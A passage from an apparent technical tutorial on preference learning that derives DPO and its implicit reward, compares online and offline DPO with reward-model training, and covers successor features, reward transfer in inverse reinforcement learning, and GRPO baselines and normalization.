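$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. To find the maximum, take the policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

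$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

If we put this expression for $r$ back into the objective, the reference model cancels and what remains is

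$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is a per-prompt offset and cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. With the network $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, the remaining term is the *implicit reward*:

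$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards as the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so no separate scoring network is needed. An implicit reward of 0 means that the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, however good or bad the answer is. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, which is the answer's reward minus the highest penalized value any policy can achieve on that prompt. Restricting rewards to this form loses no generality, because any reward function can be converted to it without changing the preferences it predicts.

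A gradient step on the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get larger updates, as in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

### One preference pair

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55. The table compares the starting point with two policies that training might produce.

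| | Log-prob., chosen | Log-prob., rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −58 | −63 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | −62 | −67 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

At the start of training, the rejected answer is about 150 times as likely as the chosen one, yet both implicit rewards are 0 because they measure only changes from the reference model. Policies A and B both predict that an annotator will prefer the chosen answer 73% of the time. Each has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, to reach that prediction. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the odds would produce the same prediction.

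The loss is the same for A and B, although B has made both answers less likely. The lost probability has moved to answers outside the pair, which annotators may never have judged.

The probabilities of chosen answers often fall during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues explain why in *From r to Q*. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so it tends to write those answers, and their implicit rewards must then fall on average. Some decline is therefore normal, but the answers that gain probability may still be bad.

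### The policy as a Q function

The derivation above treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it with each token as an action. Under the same KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include future penalties as well as future rewards. A language model calculates its token probabilities in the same way. It gives each token a number called a *logit*, raises $e$ to that number, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The logits multiplied by $\beta$ therefore act as $Q^*$, up to a constant that can differ from state to state.

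The implicit reward of a single token is then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

which is the true reward with potential shaping, or equivalently the optimal advantage. On the hard prompt from the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$ and the original policy as the reference, the optimal policy finds a good opening 32% of the time instead of 20%, and finishes it correctly 73% of the time instead of 50%. The good opening has an implicit reward of $\log(0.317/0.2) = 0.46$, although its immediate reward is 0, and the right ending has $\log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38$. Together they make 0.84, the true reward of 1 minus the prompt's penalized value of 0.16.

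A DPO policy can therefore assign credit to individual tokens even though annotators judged only finished answers. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, a summary of a post about a job offer contained an invented salary and job title, and a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model gave low implicit rewards to just those words. They checked only a few examples, qualitatively. The mathematics holds for any language model, trained or not, because each one is optimal for some reward function. How closely that function matches what people want depends on the preference data.

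The same model's win rates rose by 10% to 15% when a search kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step. Wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can still be over-optimized.

### Why the two routes should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that training a policy directly on preferences with DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and both training procedures find their exact optimum. This holds for any amount or coverage of preference data. Fitting a reward model selects the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, and reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for that function. DPO maximizes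 the same likelihood over the same set of reward functions, but represents each one as a policy from the start. The version of the theorem with a reference model also requires that the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

Information theory also gives no reason to expect a reward model to work better. A reward model can lose information from the preference data but can't add any, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgments. If using a reward model does work better, the cause must be something the theorem's assumptions exclude, such as imperfect training or networks with limited capacity.

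### Early comparisons

DPO did better than PPO in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO model's, with each method at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. People comparing the two models' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker, because the researchers could not get a public PPO model to outperform its base model and used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

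Most later comparisons instead favored methods that sample from the current policy over methods that train on fixed pairs. Swamy et al. cite 2024 studies by Xu et al., Tajwar et al., Song et al., and Tang et al. that all found this. Ivison et al. (2024) separated the effects of the data, the training procedure, and the loss. Li (2026) objects in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that the studies by Xu et al. and Ivison et al. each covered only two or three algorithms.

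DPO and PPO differ in several ways at once, including the optimizer, the use of a reward model and the source of the answers. Training is *offline* if it uses a fixed set of pairs and *online* if it uses fresh samples from the current policy. In *online DPO*, the policy generates new answers, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the policy is trained on that pair with the DPO loss. Comparing online DPO with PPO isolates the effect of the optimizer, because both use a reward model and fresh samples.

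### A controlled test of the gap

Swamy and colleagues used online DPO to compare learning with and without a reward model, keeping the optimizer and settings the same. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human preferences. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became the new preference pair.

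The theorem predicts that online and offline DPO will perform equally well, but online DPO did better. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed 10 to 12 points higher across preference datasets of different sizes. Both methods started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. Online DPO did better on the underlying training objective too, so a quirk in GPT-4o's judgments can't explain the result.

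#### Coverage and fresh samples

One proposed cause is poor *coverage*, meaning that the preference data lack some of the answers a policy might move toward. The KL penalty in the derivation applies to all answers, but the DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset, so policy B could move probability to other answers without being penalized. Online training samples from the current policy, so it can detect and penalize such a move. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods need better coverage for this reason.

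Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier work, the gap remained even when DPO was given an explicit KL penalty calculated on fresh samples, and Swamy and colleagues used the same form of regularization for both methods in their own experiments.

Jia and colleagues show that the amount of data DPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers individual states and actions, rather than whole trajectories. This can be an exponential improvement when different histories lead to the same state. In plain text generation, however, the state is the entire text so far, so covering every final state and action means covering every complete answer, and the two requirements are the same.

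Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, so it is unclear what the samples add. To test whether redundant samples make optimization easier, they generated summaries for nearly three times as many prompts, and the win rate barely changed.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They sampled all the preference pairs from the fine-tuned starting policy and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, but when it began from the starting policy, it only matched offline DPO. They regard this as unsurprising, since the reward model was relabelling the same kind of samples. The result suggests that part of the original gap between online and offline DPO came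 from training on the policy's own answers, because the gap at that starting point disappeared once offline DPO also trained on such answers.

#### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. They illustrate this with a maze. A learner can recognize a good route after a few examples showing that routes should reach the goal without crossing walls. To learn the policy directly from comparisons, the learner would need examples showing the right direction at every cell.

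On this account, the reward model learns a simple rule from relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies. Representing the reward as a policy does not make DPO's problem easier, because the policy's logits are a Q function. Computing a Q function from a reward requires working out the consequences of every token, and DPO has to learn the result from preferences alone.

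The researchers first checked that judging summaries is relatively simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They then designed two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing.

- The policy had to write two-word summaries, so that producing an answer became almost as simple as judging it. Online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point.
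- The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A judge then has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can also write the ideal summary. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but other explanations also predict them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. With ROUGE-L, the reward model doesn't have the reference summary for a new post, so its labels may be poor. The original explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data, which no experiment of this size could show.

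### Why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately

Swamy and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models that use a policy's log-probabilities as the score. Nikulkov found the same on another dataset, where DPO-style implicit models were 5.7 percentage points less accurate with 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9 points less accurate with 32 billion.

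*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, and a very unlikely answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives right answers a total probability of one in a trillion. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward model can score every right answer at least 1 point above every wrong one while its policy still produces a right answer at most once in about 45 million attempts.

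An experiment with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start, confirmed this. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but generated no valid cycles. An ordinary reward model ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly.

#### Sensitivity to wording

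Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model calculates its score. An ordinary reward model computes the score from its internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it takes probability from alternatives such as "Certainly", so the score of a good paraphrase can fall.

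In a controlled test, ordinary and implicit reward models learned to prefer four phrasings of agreement to four of disagreement. Both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On new prompts with paraphrased answers, the ordinary models ranked the answers correctly 100% of the time and the implicit models 1.9% of the time.

More realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

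| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

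Implicit reward models do worse than ordinary ones when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. The ordinary models also leave wider gaps between scores, which helps when a policy later trains on them. But when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did nearly 10 points better, which the theory does not explain.

Swamy and colleagues argued that implicit reward models rank held-out answers less accurately because generating answers is harder than judging them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment weakens this part of the argument by showing that a model can rank answers well without being able to generate them. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of generation could still explain why the final DPO policies are worse, but they suggest that sensitivity to wording may be another reason.

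### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a network can't represent the function it is supposed to learn. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty, and at first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
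|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both routes are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | The reward-model route is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy network is limited in what it can represent, reinforcement learning with the true reward finds the best policy available to that network. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preferences, which can have a lower average reward. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can't always reach the higher reward, even with a sampling scheme designed to approximate the reward objective. If only the reward model is limited, reinforcement learning maximizes the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a reward model. If both are limited in exactly the same way, reinforcement learning and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

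To apply the table, one must know whether the reward or the policy is harder to represent. Shi and colleagues give InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, since it combined a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. This difference does not necessarily favour DPO, because an optimal policy can be more complicated than the reward behind it, a point for which they cite *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), by Nika and colleagues. A small reward model may then be adequate, as it was in the summarization experiments.

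Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has a further advantage when data are limited. In their example, the reward could depend on $d$ features of an answer but depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while fitting a reward model that uses only a few features can reduce the error to about $k \log d / n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, these are $1{,}000/n$ and $69/n$, ignoring constants. The small number of relevant features is harder to exploit with DPO, because turning the reward into a policy obscures this simple structure. A more practical way of finding the features has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, so with this method the advantage is proven only when comparisons are scarce.

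### Where the gap is large, small or absent

In newer experiments, the gap depends on the task, the model and the labelling budget. Li compared training methods on grade-school mathematics, using Qwen 2.5 models and a shared codebase. The online method was a variant of GRPO.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
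| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 58.0% | |

Online training scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 1.5 points lower at 0.5 billion. Li did not run online training at 7 billion, where DPO scored 8 points higher than the untrained model. On a harder mathematics benchmark, five of the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters. The models had trained only on the easier problems, so this result is little evidence of how the methods would compare if trained on hard ones. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, and the scoring rejected correct answers in the wrong format.

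The same study trained 20 variants of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. If that holds more widely, developers have less to gain from changing DPO's loss than from changing the training data.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) shows how much the source of the data can matter. It compares online and offline DPO for training a model to predict the structure of one protein, with a scoring program labelling a fixed number of candidate structures. With 100 labels, the two methods performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 for every number of labels tested. Online DPO's fresh samples received new labels from the scoring program, so they added new information, unlike the relabelled summaries in the experiments by Swamy and colleagues.

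#### What DPO saves

DPO needs only two of standard PPO's four networks, the policy and the frozen reference model. It also generates no text during training, which removes a slow step and several settings that would need tuning. Rafailov and colleagues got their results with almost no tuning, and DPO's summaries stayed good at sampling temperatures where PPO's became much worse.

DPO saves more when each attempt involves many steps outside the model. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train agents for long research tasks, because online reinforcement learning would have required new interactions throughout training. Before DPO began, the agent made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The method still depends on a scorer, but all the scoring happens before training,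 and any mistakes remain in the dataset unless the developers collect new attempts.

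## When the input sets the goal and the difficulty

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need to put answers to different prompts on a common scale, but methods that score newly sampled answers often do. Prompts differ in what counts as success and in how often the policy succeeds, and these two differences call for different remedies.

### Giving the value function a goal

A reward function for many goals has to take the goal as an input, as in the "Paris" example. A value function for many goals needs the same input, because a state close to one goal may be far from another.

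Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single network $V(s,g)$ for every state $s$ and goal $g$. In their mazes, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so $V(s,g)$ is the discounted chance of getting from $s$ to $g$. One part of the network turns the state into a vector, another does the same for the goal, and the value is their dot product. To train the network, they put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, factorized the table into short vectors, and trained the network to output those vectors. This method was about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

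The network handled new goals better when they were similar to the ones it had trained on. After training on a random half of the goals, it predicted values for the other half that were still good enough to act on. When it trained on goals in three rooms and was tested on goals in a fourth, its policy scored only 24%, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is optimal. Earlier training still made new goals faster to learn. In one maze, the pretrained network performed well on them after 1,000 samples, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000. Bootstrapping across many goals at once was prone to instability.

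A language model's critic already takes the goal as input, because the prompt is part of every state. But a prompt can set a goal without including an answer that meets it, so giving the critic a reference answer can help.

### Recomputing values when only the reward changes

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the goal from the rest of the value function. Suppose each step's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features $\mathbf{f}$, such as the food and water the agent collects:

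$$r(s,a,s') = \mathbf{f}(s,a,s') \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ define the goal. They are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the expected return:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{f}_t + \gamma \mathbf{f}_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \mathbf{f}_{t+2} + \dots\big] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\psi}^\pi(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\psi}^\pi$ contains the *successor features*, the expected future total of each feature under policy $\pi$. When the goal changes, the dot product of $\boldsymbol{\psi}^\pi$ with the new weights gives the new action values.

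For example, an agent passes through two rooms and makes one choice in each. The first room offers 3 units of food or 1 of water, and the second offers 1 of food or 3 of water. The agent has learned two policies, one that always takes food and one that always takes water. The table shows the undiscounted action values in the first room.

| First choice | Policy afterwards | $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ (food, water) | $Q$ if only food counts | $Q$ if only water counts | $Q$ if both count |
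|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Always food | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Water | Always food | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Food | Always water | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Water | Always water | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If both count, each learned policy earns 4. An agent that compares the action values under both policies takes food first, because its value of 6 is the highest. In the second room it does the same and takes water, for a total of 6, the best possible. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalized policy improvement* and prove that, with exact values, the result is never worse than any of the stored policies. They also bound the loss relative to the optimal policy, and this bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. The bound includes the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the guarantee can be loose.

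The researchers tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in which the rewards for three kinds of object kept changing. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. It also worked when the agent had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 targets also improved on 8 others, but its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had built the test goals into the representation.

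The method's main limitation is that its features must be able to express every new reward. A rubric that keeps the same criteria for every prompt and changes only their weights would meet this requirement, but it is hard to see which small set of features could express a separate answer key for each mathematics problem. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) note in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that goal-conditioned networks rely instead on interpolating between task descriptions.

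### What still works after a change

If someone replaces the thermostat's heater with a weaker one, the reward function stays the same, but the value of 65°F falls because the room takes longer to warm up. The best policy may now turn the heater on earlier. The table shows what has to change in general.

| | New goal | New dynamics | New policy, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Replace | Keep | Keep |
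| Successor features | Keep | Relearn | Relearn |
| Value function | Relearn | Relearn | Relearn |
| Policy | Relearn | Relearn | |

*Dynamics* here means how the environment responds to actions. The "keep" in the first row is the usual argument for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which learns a reward function from an expert's behavior instead of copying the expert's actions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) states that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, while a reward can in principle transfer.

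#### Old dynamics inside a learned reward

A learned reward transfers to a new environment only if it doesn't contain values from the old one. Suppose a delivery agent gets −1 per step and can take a northern road of 2 steps or a southern road of 4. The optimal advantage of setting off south is −2, and every other step along either road has an advantage of 0. These advantages work perfectly as rewards until roadworks make each northern step succeed only one time in five. The northern road then takes 10 steps on average, so the southern road is better under the true reward. But the old advantages still total 0 for the northern road and −2 for the southern one, so an agent that maximizes them keeps going north.

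Demonstrations in one environment can't rule out such rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who maximize reward plus a bonus of weight $\lambda$ for varying their actions. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

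explains the expert's policy $\pi$ exactly. With $v = 0$, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy, which is no more transferable than the policy itself. DPO's implicit reward for a single token has a similar form. This does no harm in plain text generation, where adding a token always has the same effect, but it could matter for a model whose tools change.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. The method requires the learned reward to depend only on the current state, because potential shaping also involves the next state. That restriction is not enough for every kind of data. In the analysis by Marklund and colleagues, a reward learned from preferences depended only on the state but equaled the optimal value.

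A second environment provides more information. If two experts share a reward but face different dynamics or discounts, both must fit the formula above with the same $r$, so for every state and action

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) - \lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s).$$

With $|S|$ states, these linear equations have $2|S|$ unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank $2|S| - 1$. They also prove that no number of experts is enough to do this if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A shopkeeper who likes rain and one who doesn't will behave the same way, since neither can affect it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the agent's control. They also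 show that a reward can sometimes transfer without being fully identified.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the dynamics are. A reward learned from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, and under suitable conditions a reward learned from one environment transfers to slightly changed dynamics. Villin and colleagues choose the environments actively, with an algorithm that first cycles through the available environments and then collects demonstrations wherever they would add the most information about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

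Without a second environment, a reward learned under one set of dynamics can't be guaranteed to work under another, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for a wide class of models of the expert. It also can't be guaranteed to work under a new discount factor, even one close to the original. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that assuming the wrong discount factor for the expert can produce an incorrect reward that still reproduces the expert's behavior exactly. With more than two experts, though, few combinations of discount factors fitted the data.

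#### Failure away from the demonstrations

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a standard method four demonstrations of an agent moving to the center of a square. The learned reward was high near the demonstrated paths and gave no useful guidance elsewhere, whereas a good reward would rise toward the center from every direction. The method maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, which encourages it to reward the states the expert visited.

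Their alternative trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far its actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce that difference. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to give useful guidance in states that the expert never visited. In difficult tests with new starts and goals on two robot-control tasks, this approach succeeded more than twice as often as the other methods.

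For language models, the practical advantage of a reward function is that several policies can train on it, as long as it correctly scores answers that differ from those it was trained on.

### How unequal difficulty adds noise

Even a perfect reward function leaves the problem of difficulty. In a batch with equal numbers of the easy and hard prompts, which the policy solves 90% and 10% of the time, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, as in the example of the flat critic. This splits into the variance within each prompt and the variance between prompts:

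$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

Subtracting each prompt's success rate removes the second part, which is 64% of the total, whereas subtracting the same baseline of 0.5 for all prompts removes none of it.

A smaller variance in the advantages usually means a less noisy update, but not always. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the update is

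$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2\, Q\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2\big]},$$

which equals the value only if the size of the score $\nabla \log \pi$ is unrelated to the return. In the earlier example with a single weight, rare answers have larger scores, and $b^*$ is 0.9 for the hard prompt and 0.1 for the easy one. There, a shared baseline of 0.5 gives updates with a standard deviation of 0.12, half the 0.24 of the per-prompt baseline. A language model's score combines the effects of many tokens on many weights, so its size probably depends less on whether the answer is right.

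Evidence from language models favors per-prompt baselines. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) found that subtracting an estimate of each prompt's success rate cut the variance of the advantages by nearly 50%. Without this baseline, accuracy on a mathematics competition was much lower.

#### An earlier version of the problem

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter studied the optimal baseline in 2004. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) extended this work to baselines that also depend on an "input", an outside process that continues after the agent acts, such as the jobs arriving at a pair of servers. Even if the agent sends a job to the better server, the return is poor when a burst of large jobs follows. A value function based only on the current queues can't account for that burst,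 however accurate it is.

Mao and colleagues therefore gave the baseline the whole future sequence of jobs, which is available during training. This adds no bias because the agent's actions don't affect which jobs arrive. A critic can use a reference answer under the same condition. In the server task, the variance of the gradient fell fiftyfold and the reward on new sequences rose by 33%. In three simulated robot tasks with wind, floating tiles or a moving target, the reward was 1.25 to 3 times as high.

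One way to learn a baseline that depends on the input is to run the policy several times on the same input sequence, adapt a value network to half of the runs, and use that network as the baseline for the other half. GRPO similarly compares several attempts at the same input. However, a language model sees the whole prompt before it acts, so an exact value function would already account for the prompt's difficulty. Search results and users' replies are also outside inputs, but they often depend on what the model wrote, so a baseline that used them could bias the update.

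### The group mean

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. If $\bar r$ is their mean and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation, the advantage of every token in answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The group mean also contains a preference reward model's offset $c(x)$, so the offset cancels exactly:

$$\big(r_i + c(x)\big) - \big(\bar r + c(x)\big) = r_i - \bar r.$$

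The standard deviation doesn't change either. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) notes that GRPO compares answers to the same question, just as the rankings used to train reward models do.

A critic has to learn the offset. In the earlier table of offsets, model B's scores average 1.85 on the easy prompt and 8.95 on the hard prompt. If the critic predicts 1.85 for both, a right answer to the hard prompt gets an advantage of 8.45 and a wrong one gets 6.95. The errors cancel on average over many samples, but until the critic learns the offset, each update on the hard prompt raises the probability of whichever answer the policy wrote.

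The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't independent of that answer as a baseline should be. The effect is small, because

$$r_i - \bar r = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\big(r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards}\big).$$

Without the division by $\sigma_r$, using the group's mean reward as the baseline is the same as using the mean reward of the other $G - 1$ answers and multiplying the step by $1 - 1/G$.

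A mean of a few answers is noisy. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, using the mean of seven other answers as the baseline gives about one-seventh more variance than using the exact value. In the two-prompt example, this raises the variance of the advantages from 0.09 to 0.10, still far below 0.25.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ changes each prompt's weight. For right-or-wrong rewards and a very large group, $\sigma_r = \sqrt{V(1-V)}$, where $V$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Prompts with success rates closest to 0 or 1 have the smallest $\sigma_r$, so the division enlarges their updates most. The table shows the weight of each prompt relative to one that the policy solves half the time. The effects of smaller groups are calculated from the binomial distribution.

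| Success rate | Relative weight, very large groups | Relative weight, groups of eight | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 92% |

Training then no longer maximizes the average success rate. With very large groups, it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{V}$. With groups of eight, a small update that raises the success rate by 1.0 point on a prompt at 10% and lowers it by 1.2 points on a prompt at 50% counts as progress, although the average falls. The easy and hard prompts of the running example have the same $\sigma_r$, so dividing by it doesn't change the balance between them.

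The distortion can be much larger with continuous rewards. Two answers with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 get advantages of +1 and −1, as if the scores were 1 and 0. This restores the gradient when an accurate reward model gives closely spaced scores, but it also magnifies scoring noise when the answers are equally good. In control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude between groups, so dividing by them can overweight groups that contain little information. For these tasks, they mainly used Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division.

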